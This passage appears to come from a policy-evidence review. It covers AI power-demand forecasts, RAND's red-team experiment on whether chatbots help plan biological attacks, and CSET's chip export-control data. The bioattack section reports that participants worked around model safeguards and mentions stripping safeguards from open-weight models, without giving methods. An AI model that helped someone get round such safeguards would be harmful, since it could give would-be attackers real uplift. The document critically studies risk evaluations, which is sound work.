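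EPRI's 2026 projection is the most useful of these for grid planning because a planner can check it project by project. In the low scenario, most data centres under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning open by 2030, and data centres use 9% of US electricity. In the middle scenario, everything under construction opens, along with three quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning, and the share rises to 13%. The forecast is still not stable, however. The 9% in the low scenario is about the same as the top of EPRI's 2024 range, which the World Resources Institute reports as 4.6% to 9.1%.

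### Conditions that disappeared

RAND's 68 GW is a conditional projection of the power AI would need if the supply of chips kept growing exponentially. A demand forecast would also have to judge whether that growth will continue. The ITU, a UN agency, repeated the 68 and 327 GW figures in its 2025 governance report but described the demand as "driven by" the growth. This wording presents the growth as a cause rather than a condition, so a minister reading it has no reason to ask how likely the growth is.

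The organisations that make the projections have been careless too. The study by EPRI and Epoch AI captions one chart as a "forecast" of the power "required" to train the largest models, which could be read as either kind of statement. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch report, states that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030 across all key trends", but in the next sentence claims only that continued growth is feasible. The evidence for feasibility is much better, because a run can be feasible without anyone choosing to pay for it. Epoch lists reasons why the trends might break, including a change in investors' mood and tight regulation.

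RAND followed its projection with work on where the electricity could come from. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) covers 17 sites belonging to the US Department of Energy. Its summary describes AI as already "driving unprecedented increases" in electricity use and moves directly to ways of meeting the demand. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* recommends faster permits, quicker grid connections and equipment that gets more out of existing power lines. These measures would be worth considering even if AI needed far less than 327 GW, so the missing condition matters little here. It would matter more in a decision to build power stations, because somebody has to pay for them even if the data centres are never built.

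News coverage of the study by EPRI and Epoch was mixed. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* reported that scaling could slow down because of rising costs and better efficiency. Behr (2025), in *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants*, included the words "if it continues" in the opening sentence but not in the headline. The line below the headline wrongly gave 50 GW as the possible peak for all US electricity, when American power stations already produced 477 GW on average in 2023.

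Forecasting errors in either direction are expensive. In the 1970s, a public power agency in Washington State started five nuclear plants because it expected demand to keep rising. The energy shocks of that decade broke the trend, and the agency completed only one plant. Some customers in the region are still paying for the others, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Georgia Power made the opposite mistake. In 2022 it announced that it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier, partly because of data centres. (The 17 presumably refers to the increase in demand, since the utility compared it to four new nuclear units.)

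Epoch projects that if training compute grows about fourfold a year until 2030, the largest training run will need about 6 GW. A planner can use this figure safely by stating that condition with it, but has to judge separately how likely that growth is and in which state the run would take place.

### Growth by late 2026

Chip sales are the best available test of the 2024 analysis. Epoch expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each year's chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's, so the total computing power of new chips should have grown 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold, within that range. Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, while Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

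Growth of 2.5-fold is well short of the fourfold growth in training compute that the 6 GW projection depends on. Developers can narrow the gap by training for longer, using 8-bit numbers and giving a larger share of their chips to one run, but each of these methods has a limit.

The same figure, however, implies higher total power demand. If energy efficiency has improved 1.28-fold a year, as Epoch assumed, the power that new chips need has nearly doubled every year. Extending that rate from 5 GW in 2025 would bring US AI power demand to about 150 GW in 2030, three times the projection by EPRI and Epoch and close to half of RAND's worldwide total. RAND's total therefore looks less excessive, at least as an estimate of the power the chip trend would require.

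Electricity use has risen much less sharply so far. US data centres used 180 terawatt-hours in 2024, just over 4% of the country's electricity. *Powering Data* (Kim 2026) gives the breakdown by region. EPRI's figure for early 2026 was 4% to 5%. A national percentage is a blunt measure, and chips take time to install after they are bought. But on RAND's path, AI alone would have to use 3% to 4% of US electricity in 2027, nearly as much as all US data centres used in 2024, if the US has half of the capacity and runs it at half load.

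## RAND's experiment on AI and biological attack planning

Claims about AI and biological attacks are harder to test than energy projections, which planners can compare with what happens by 2030. Such attacks are very rare, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments. RAND ran an early one and reported in January 2024 that teams with AI chatbots had planned attacks no better than teams without them. US officials have since cited RAND's work in a proposal to license the most advanced AI models and in a report that favoured keeping open models available.

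### Teams and scoring

Mouton and colleagues set out to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from having AI help. They wrote four attack scenarios and gave each one to three teams, 12 teams in all. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. One of these teams had a model called LLM A, and the other had LLM B. The researchers kept the models' real names secret so that readers wouldn't draw conclusions about particular products, but both models were available in summer 2023.

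Each team had three members, ideally a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with LLMs. They had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours each, to write an attack plan. They could use only English-language sources and had to stay off the dark web. Three extra teams brought the number of participants to 45. RAND supplied 27 of them and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, the other 18.

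Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology was feasible, and four judged whether the operation was. After scoring the plans on their own, they met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained it first, followed by the one with the highest, and then everyone submitted a final score. RAND combined the biological score *B* and the operational score *O* into a viability score:

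$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

A plan's overall score is the geometric mean of its two scores, which penalises uneven plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2. The scores cover only planning, and nobody did laboratory work.

### Results

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
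| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower than the four without. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Neither model had a statistically significant effect. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The experts considered none of the plans good enough to carry out.

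The largest advantage for AI was in operational feasibility, where the LLM A teams scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14). The LLM A teams scored 0.50 points lower on biological feasibility. RAND tested two models on two kinds of feasibility, so one fairly large gap in AI's favour could easily be due to chance.

The chat records help explain the overall result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams went back to ordinary web searches. LLM B refused less often, but its teams spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The experiment therefore tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Mouton and colleagues didn't test models without safeguards or models trained further for attack planning.

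The researchers also acknowledge that they might have found no difference even if AI were dangerous. The participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, or the design of the exercise may have prevented anyone from writing a good plan.

RAND gave the three extra teams an LLM and assigned them to the third scenario. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15. No similar teams worked with only the internet, so it is impossible to tell whether AI helped these two. The third team was highly skilled at getting around safeguards and received the highest score, 5.24. RAND attributed its success to careful reading of published research, with little contribution from the LLM. The score is too generous, because the team finished late and only four experts assessed its plan,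 without the meeting that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would put the team below the 5.11 that a regular team with LLM A received in the second scenario.

RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had an LLM. A single team could also affect the result considerably. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the exercise's premise and scored lower than any other internet-only team. Leaving out that scenario would change the average difference from −0.22 to −0.57.

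### What 12 teams can rule out

The scores in the table are enough to work out what the experiment could have missed. The first step is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two averages would vary if RAND repeated the exercise with new teams:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of teams with and without an LLM, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of their scores, a measure of spread. The standard deviation is 0.99 for the eight LLM teams and 0.58 for the four internet-only teams, so the standard error is 0.46 points. The difference of −0.22 is about half a standard error, which matches RAND's published test statistic of −0.49.

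With so few teams, an observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 2.24 standard errors, or about one point. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0, but if AI truly improved plans by one point, the observed difference would fall short of significance about half the time. Researchers usually design experiments to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. Here, that would require a true improvement of about 3.1 standard errors, or 1.4 points.

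| True improvement from AI | Average score rises from 3.5 to | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4.0 | 17% |
| 1.0 points | 4.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 points | 5.0 | 83% |
| 2.0 points | 5.5 | 97% |

On RAND's scale, a plan that scores 3 has significant flaws and needs substantial revision, while one that scores 5 has several modest flaws. AI could therefore have improved teams' plans by half the difference between these two levels, and the experiment would have had a 50% chance of not detecting it.

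The 95% confidence interval for the actual result runs from 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. This is decent evidence against a two-point improvement, but it is compatible with a half-point improvement. For LLM A alone, the interval is much wider, from 1.8 points worse to 2.0 points better, because there were only four teams in each group.

These calculations treat the two models as one, estimate the spread from only 12 scores, assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed, and ignore that each scenario had one team of each kind. Comparing teams within scenarios gives a slightly wider interval, from 1.4 points worse to 1.0 better, because there are only four scenarios to compare. None of these calculations shows how a point on the scale relates to the chance that a real attack succeeds.

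Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. That estimate looks too low. With 120 teams and the same spread, a difference of 0.22 would have a p-value of about 0.13. It would take about 190 teams for that difference to reach significance, and about 400 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The report also puts biological attacks at 0.0001% of the terrorist attacks in a global database. The correct share is 0.017% (36 of 209,706), more than 100 times as high. The error doesn't affect the experiment, but it shows that a peer-reviewed report still needs checking. Two of the three reviewers were affiliated with RAND, and the third was a former head of operational testing at the US Department of Defense.

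### The Bulletin's criticism and OpenAI's experiment

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) criticised both RAND's study and a similar one by OpenAI. OpenAI had people work alone and asked them to find the key information for a single misuse scenario. It concluded that its GPT-4 model provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

OpenAI's conclusion depended on a statistical correction for making many comparisons, which will probably produce some significant differences by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 40%. A correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. According to Walsh, OpenAI's results would have been significant without it, and critics questioned whether it was appropriate.

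Corrections of this kind are normal, and dropping one after seeing the data would be bad practice, but they also make it easier to miss a real effect. In a safety test, that may be worse than a false alarm, so a company that reports only the corrected result has chosen which error to risk. It would be better to publish the size of the difference with its confidence interval and let officials decide how much uplift to tolerate.

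Walsh also objected to OpenAI's scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even if those were all correct. Someone who found most of the information could therefore score about the same as someone who found none.

His main criticism is that both studies were too small. He argues that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. That is true, but RAND's teams with AI did slightly worse than those without it, so a larger study that confirmed the difference of −0.22 would have shown that AI hindered planning. The better argument for a larger study is that it might have produced a different estimate.

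His point about the unnamed models is stronger. Without their names, other researchers can't repeat the test on the same models or tell whether a newer model is better than the ones RAND used. Withholding the names protected two companies from unfair conclusions about their products, but it made the result much harder to update.

The four scenarios are an advantage of RAND's study, as Walsh recognises. OpenAI's single scenario may not be typical of others.

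### From October 2023 to the end of 2025

RAND had already published an interim report on the same exercise on 16 October 2023, before comparing the plans. Its newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), reported that LLMs could produce "concerning outputs" that might assist in planning an attack. It added that nobody yet knew whether these outputs went beyond the harmful information already online.

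Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, soon criticized the interim report for oversimplifying what it takes to make a biological weapon, according to DailyAI. He argued that an LLM might save some time over a search engine, but somebody would still have to do the hard laboratory work.

In the final report, Mouton and colleagues again described troubling outputs, but this time they compared them with public sources and concluded that the outputs mostly repeated what was already online. This answered the question that the interim report had left open, at least for planning. The two reports didn't contradict each other, but people could quote the outputs from October to warn about AI or the comparison from January to reassure.

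RAND's publicity made the January finding sound more certain than it was. RAND's newsletter of 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, announced that the results suggested "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor. But RAND had tested two models from the previous summer, and Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

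The report also claims more than its statistics support. One of its key findings is that attack planning was beyond what the LLMs of summer 2023 could assist with. The chat records give this some support, because the researchers found no output in them that gave the LLM teams a meaningful advantage. The scores suggest only that any improvement was probably less than about a point.

Later in 2024, two researchers from RAND and three from Johns Hopkins University urged governments, in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, to work out more quickly which risks need the most attention and how to test for them.

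The clearest disagreement with the January report also came from RAND. In the preprint *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) describe conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for a laboratory procedure relevant to producing viruses, and conclude that AI can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They say in the abstract that this challenges recent claims that current models pose minimal risk.

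Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the argument from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and can't easily get from written instructions. If tacit knowledge is essential, a chatbot that gives correct instructions may still be of little use to a beginner. They reply that much of what such a project needs can be put into words, and they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb.

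The paper shows that these models could give correct instructions. But it doesn't measure uplift, because no comparison group tried to find the same instructions with a search engine. No one followed the instructions in a laboratory either. RAND published the paper as part of its "expert insights" series, which it describes as perspectives on policy issues, rather than as a research report.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

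A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. This is the kind of evidence needed to address LeCun's objection, and it doesn't support the claim that AI makes tacit knowledge unimportant.

The trial is much larger than RAND's exercise, but it has a similar weakness. The percentages represent four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points lower with AI to about seven higher, so the results are compatible even with AI doubling the success rate. For a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, AI would have to raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

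The trial used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old by October 2026. It tested novices, while Brent and McKelvey wrote about motivated users. Someone with laboratory training might benefit more from AI, or might already know what it could tell them.

| Study | Models | What people did | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two from summer 2023 | Planned attacks in teams | Internet only | 0.22 points lower with AI |
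| OpenAI, as described by Walsh | GPT-4 | Looked for information alone | No chatbot | "At most a mild uplift" |
| Brent and McKelvey | Three from 2024 | Asked for laboratory guidance | None | Accurate guidance |
| Laboratory trial, 2026 | Mid-2025 models | Laboratory work | No AI help | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

The studies measure different things, so the table can't show whether uplift has grown since 2023.

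In a review of research on AI and biological risk, Hooker and her co-authors describe the existing studies as "nascent" and often speculative, but conclude that the literature suggests current models pose no immediate risk. If the studies are that weak, they provide little support for that conclusion.

### A letter from four senators

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to the Senate's leaders on AI policy, proposing that developers should need a licence before releasing the most advanced future models. Their letter cites RAND among those who had found that some AI models could produce outputs that would assist a biological attack (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

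The footnote cites the interim report of October 2023, and the senators didn't mention the final report, which had come out 12 weeks earlier. The footnote's access date is 18 December 2023, but many of the other footnotes have access dates in February 2024, when the final report was already available. The senators' staff had presumably gone back to those sources but not to RAND's.

The senators described the interim findings fairly. They acknowledged that a dedicated person could find much of the information online, and argued that the danger was clearer when non-experts could get it all from one tool. But RAND had since tested a version of that argument. Teams with an LLM wrote no better plans than teams with a search engine, and the two teams with the least knowledge of biology did badly despite having an LLM. The letter omitted this evidence, which is limited for the reasons above but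 was the most relevant RAND had.

The letter also makes its sources look more independent than they were. It lists Gryphon Scientific separately from RAND, although Gryphon had helped design RAND's experiment and supplied 18 of its participants. Elsewhere it cites Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, who directed the RAND centre that oversaw the research.

### The Commerce Department's report on open models

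The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the final report when it advised the White House in July 2024 on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run these models privately and remove their safeguards.

*Public Safety*, a chapter of that NTIA report, states that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on these tasks compared with information on the internet. The claim covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Its footnote cites no supporting study and mentions only a possible counterexample, a Google system that predicts protein shapes. Four other footnotes in the same part of the chapter cite Mouton and colleagues, so RAND's result probably influenced the sentence.

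RAND's experiment can't support a statement that broad. It covered only biological attacks and two models from about a year earlier, with their safeguards on. The safeguards matter most for a report on open weights, because a model that refuses to answer may be much more helpful once someone removes them. ChatGPT-4o, one of the models Brent and McKelvey later tested, was already available when NTIA wrote about "current models". Brent and McKelvey didn't measure uplift, so their paper doesn't show that NTIA was wrong, but nobody at RAND had compared that model with the internet alone either.

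NTIA was more careful elsewhere in the chapter. Citing the same RAND report, it wrote that the difference between what open models and other sources can provide "remains unclear", and that earlier evaluations may not cover all the available models. Both statements are accurate, but they fit poorly with the flat claim that no current model offers uplift. Another footnote cites Mouton and colleagues on the difficulty of monitoring people who modify open models, a subject their experiment didn't examine.

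### Three errors

| Error | Where it appears | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the interim report after the final one | Senators' letter, Office of Senator Jack Reed | LLMs produced worrying text, but teams with them planned no better |
| Reading "no difference found" as "no risk" | January 2024 newsletter, RAND; NTIA | A large improvement in planning was unlikely |
| Taking old models for new | January 2024 newsletter, RAND; NTIA | The result applied to two models from summer 2023 |

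The first error made AI look more dangerous than RAND's latest evidence suggested, the second made it look safer, and the third can do either. Brent and McKelvey called the three models they tested "contemporary" in their June 2025 preprint, and RAND kept the word in the title when it published the paper on 31 December 2025. By then all three models were more than a year old. If newer models are more capable, the paper understates the risk, but if their safeguards have improved, it may overstate what an ordinary user can get from them.

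Officials could avoid the first error by checking for a newer version on the day they sign a document. The second is harder to avoid because RAND made the claim in its newsletter, and busy officials will often read only the newsletter. An accurate sentence would have been hardly any longer: "In an exercise with 12 teams, two AI models from summer 2023 did not measurably improve plans for a biological attack."

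The errors probably had little effect on what either document recommended. The senators wanted rules for future models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and Mouton and colleagues had left open whether future models would be dangerous. The senators' framework later became a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. NTIA based its advice on how little anyone knew. It considered the marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify and recommended gathering evidence first, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

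## CSET's data on chips, talent and China in US export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many machines for making them. Officials who write export rules need a broad and current picture of another country's industry, army and workforce. CSET has tried to supply one by mapping who makes each part of a chip, counting people who work or train in AI, and collecting purchase notices that the Chinese military publishes online.

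### A map of the chip industry

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divided chipmaking into segments, estimated how much each one adds to the value of chips, and calculated each country's share of it. They worked from company accounts, market research and industry statistics, mostly for 2019.

| Segment | Share of total value | US firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
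| Software for designing chips | 1.5% | 96% | Under 1% |
| Tools for chip factories | 14.9% | 44% | 1% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 14% |
| All segments, including some not listed | 100% | 39% | 6% |

The last row is an average of each country's market shares, weighted by the value each segment adds. For example, China's 7% share of fabrication contributes 2.7 points to its 6% total because fabrication adds 38.4% of the value. Firms from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe have another 53% of the total.

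For export controls, the individual rows matter more than the total. Design software is a tiny part of the industry, but chips with billions of transistors are too complex to design by hand, and nearly all of the software is American. Khan and colleagues call an item a "chokepoint" if advanced chips require it, only the United States and its allies make it, and China can barely make it or can't make it at all. Their list includes the best lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and lesser-known tools such as advanced deposition equipment and some ion implanters.

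The map assigns a company to the country of its headquarters, so a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes in China counts as Taiwanese. This is reasonable for working out which government could pressure the firm, but it is little help in predicting what a blockade would stop. The rule can also produce odd results. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the part of CSET that builds its public data tools, describes the chip designer Arm as UK-based and Japanese-owned. Khan and colleagues counted Arm's 43% share of reusable chip designs as European, but the current online map, ETO's *Supply Chain Explorer*, uses the headquarters of the ultimate parent company, which would make the same designs Japanese.

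Some of the figures come from vendors and industry groups that don't fully disclose their methods. ETO staff say in the documentation for the *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* that they find these sources credible but couldn't vet them in detail.

### Counting researchers and graduates

Counts of AI researchers usually start from published papers, which miss people whose employers don't let them publish. Counts of graduates usually start from degree records, which include many people who will never work on AI. According to CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory*, its main current tool for measuring talent is PATHWISE, which maps the workforce and education in emerging technologies across US regions.

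Neither kind of count shows where a graduate will be working in five years, so people can cite the same large number of Chinese students in American laboratories to argue for opposite immigration policies. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* recommends that Congress exempt people with PhDs in certain scientific fields from the green card cap, as one way to get more chipmaking equipment built in the United States. But President Trump's May 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students with ties to their country's military technology programme.

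The share of graduates who stay in the United States would help decide between them, but a table of graduates by nationality doesn't include it. If most stay, a ban mainly deprives the United States of engineers. If most leave, the case for a ban is stronger, though an official would still need to know how many could have learned the same things at home or in Canada, which the table also omits.

### What the Chinese military publishes

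The People's Liberation Army (PLA) and China's state-owned defence companies post notices when they want to buy something and when they have chosen a supplier. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used 66,207 notices posted between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About 21,000 of them announced contracts, for everything from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the names of the public contracts for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and got 523 results. They removed 180 that had nothing to do with AI, including some about military education that had matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9% of the public contracts.

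Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what share of all military purchasing these records represent. About a quarter of the notices and roughly one in eight of the contract awards were marked confidential or secret, and those are only the classified purchases that appear in the dataset. The AI contracts with a stated price averaged $240,000. At that average, all 343 would have been worth about $82 million, only 0.14% of what the PLA spends on equipment in eight months. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the biggest programmes are probably classified.

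Even the unclassified records may be incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a report by the data vendor Datenna, draws on more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020. That averages about 100,000 every eight months, so CSET may have had two thirds of the available records. The comparison is rough because Datenna and CSET may not count the same kinds of notice.

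Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and call this a floor. They appear to have multiplied the 1.9% by an equipment budget of about $86 billion, which assumes that AI contracts are as large on average as other contracts. The AI contracts they found total only about $120 million a year. Real spending may well be above $1.6 billion because of the classified programmes, but the estimate depends on the assumption about contract size, so it isn't a floor.

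CSET's later dataset is larger. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and used language models to sort them and extract the details. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, which they call a small fraction of Chinese military spending. They say they cannot claim that the records are representative, and that some are missing for the first four months of 2023. They also report that notices rose by 16% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but the increase from 1,039 to 1,249 is 20%.

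The counts of 343 PLA AI contracts from eight months of 2020 and 2,857 from two later years are not directly comparable, because the later study used a different search and a broad definition of AI that covers virtual reality and logistics systems. Some of the near tripling in the monthly rate could therefore come from the definition.

### Silicon Twist

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examines records from 2020 to identify which AI chips the Chinese military was ordering. Fifotech's *AMD, NVIDIA, Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army Warns Report* describes the steps of the search.

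| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Notices of all kinds | 66,321 |
| Contracts to supply equipment | 21,088 |
| Contracts that matched keywords for processors and similar parts | 323 |
| Contracts for AI chips | 24 |
| Contracts with details of a specific product | 11 |

About one PLA equipment contract in 880 was for AI chips. CSET identified 97 individual chips in the 24 contracts, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel or Microsemi. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most such chips. The PLA bought them through seven Chinese intermediaries, none of which was on the US government's lists of restricted buyers. CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export licence from any government.

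A search for chips by name misses those inside finished systems, which the PLA often buys off the shelf. In the same records, Fedasiuk and colleagues found that a PLA unit ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" in November 2020 from a Nanjing company whose products run on Nvidia processors. If the contract named only the system, the search would have missed the chip.

CSET also reported finding no public order for a high-end AI chip of Chinese design, but its 11 detailed contracts are too few to show that such orders were rare. Even if those contracts were a random sample, Chinese chips could have accounted for about 24% of all such contracts and still had a 5% chance of not appearing, since (1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05. The contracts weren't a random sample, and the PLA may have bought domestic chips through channels it doesn't publish.

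According to Fifotech, CSET admitted that it could not tell whether the chips ever arrived. CSET's one-page summary is less careful. It refers to chips "sold to the Chinese military" and to cases that "prove" the military gains access through intermediaries, although the records show only contracts. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) misreported the 97 chips as "some 97 public records", four times the number of contracts CSET had found.

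A few ordinary purchases from unlisted suppliers are enough to show the study's point about the law, that a list of forbidden buyers has a gap. The 97 chips are useless as a measure of the PLA's computing power, since Meta trained a single model on 16,384. The wider set of contracts also supports the legal point, because only 8% of the 273 companies that Fedasiuk and colleagues identified as suppliers of AI equipment appeared on US control and sanctions lists.

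CSET proposed controlling chips by their technical features, regardless of the buyer, and getting Taiwan, South Korea and other partners to do the same. It advised against an embargo on AI chips. CSET estimated that China accounted for about a quarter of the world's AI chip consumption, and an embargo would have cost American designers billions of dollars a year.

### From the data to the rules

The October 2022 controls came a few months later. They defined the restricted chips by processing power and by the speed of their links to other chips, which is the kind of rule CSET had asked for. But they went further than CSET had advised by restricting chips above those limits for the whole of China, which came close to the embargo it had warned against. The United States also acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join. Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*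 describes a second part of the policy, a ban on sales of chipmaking equipment. The closer match for that ban is the map by Khan and colleagues, which lists tools that China could not make.

The rules resemble CSET's work, but other people were making similar arguments, so the resemblance doesn't show who persuaded whom. Citations would be better evidence, though the clearest ones don't connect CSET's work to the decision. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) lists the supply-chain map and another CSET report among earlier studies. It came out two years after the controls and is about how the US military can get chips, not how to deny them to China. CSET's *U.S. tightens chip export rules to China, hitting Nvidia and AMD* records that Nikkei Asia used CSET's findings in its report on the new limits, but this shows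 only what a journalist had read.

Staff moves connect CSET to the controls more directly. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, took senior technology posts at the White House in March 2021. He left to run RAND in mid-2022, before the controls came out. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council in January 2021 and was still there when the controls came out. Saif Khan, the first author of the supply-chain map, went on to work on technology policy at the Council.

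People who had made or used the data were therefore close to the decision, and they are unlikely to have forgotten it. But they may have favoured controls before they joined CSET. Their presence also doesn't explain why the government chose a near-embargo when Silicon Twist had argued against an embargo. It seems likely that CSET's work made this kind of policy easier to design, and that officials decided for themselves how far to take it.

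### A map of where to press

Khan and colleagues showed which machines China could not make for itself, but not that withholding them would keep China from making advanced chips. That would also depend on how quickly Chinese firms could build substitutes, how many machines they had already bought, and whether allied governments would keep to the same rules.

AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues for export controls at the narrowest chokepoint, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts, and the Dutch government has blocked exports of them to China since 2019. AEI adds that EUV machines are the best way to make advanced chips, but older lithography machines can do some of the work. A supply chain map can therefore show EUV machines as indispensable when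 they are only much better than the alternative.

Critics argued that controls would weaken the chokepoints they relied on. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, wrote that they give China a reason to develop its own tools and to buy from third countries, at the expense of American firms. Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, had warned six months before the controls that Washington was more likely to restrict too much than too little. But Ryan Fedasiuk, lead author of *Silicon Twist*, told the news site FedScoop that China's push for its own chip industry already seemed "dialed up to 11", and he doubted that controls would speed it up.

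He was talking about state money, though, and he has a point there, since China was already spending heavily before 2022. Reinsch's argument also applies to customers. A Chinese factory that can buy a proven American tool has little reason to risk production on a local one, however large the subsidies to the local toolmaker. Once the American tool is unavailable or might become so, the local toolmaker gets orders and a chance to improve.

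The later data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reports that Chinese firms made notable gains in deposition, etching and wafer-polishing tools from 2019 to 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint. CSET's *Export Controls* reports further gains in 2025, including in ion implanters, and losses in assembly, testing and packaging tools. The 2021 list of chokepoints included advanced deposition tools and some ion implanters, while assembly and packaging tools were among China's strengths at the time. An official who still used that list in 2026 would have overestimated some American leverage and missed China's losses in assembly and packaging tools.

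Market share is an imperfect measure of this because Chinese toolmakers can gain share when their tools improve or when Chinese factories buy a lot of equipment quickly. The Explorer holds no historical data, so users can't check when a change began.

The Explorer's data were old for most of the time that officials were revising the controls. The tool went online on 19 October 2022, 12 days after the rule, with data mostly from 2019, and did not get a major update until July 2025.

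| Date | Change to US controls | Main data year of CSET's map |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | 2019 |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that covered the A800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the first ones | 2019 |
| December 2024 | 140 companies added to a restricted list, new limits on high-bandwidth memory | 2019 |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on Nvidia's H20 | 2019 |
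| December 2025 | Licences possible for Nvidia's H200 | 2024 |

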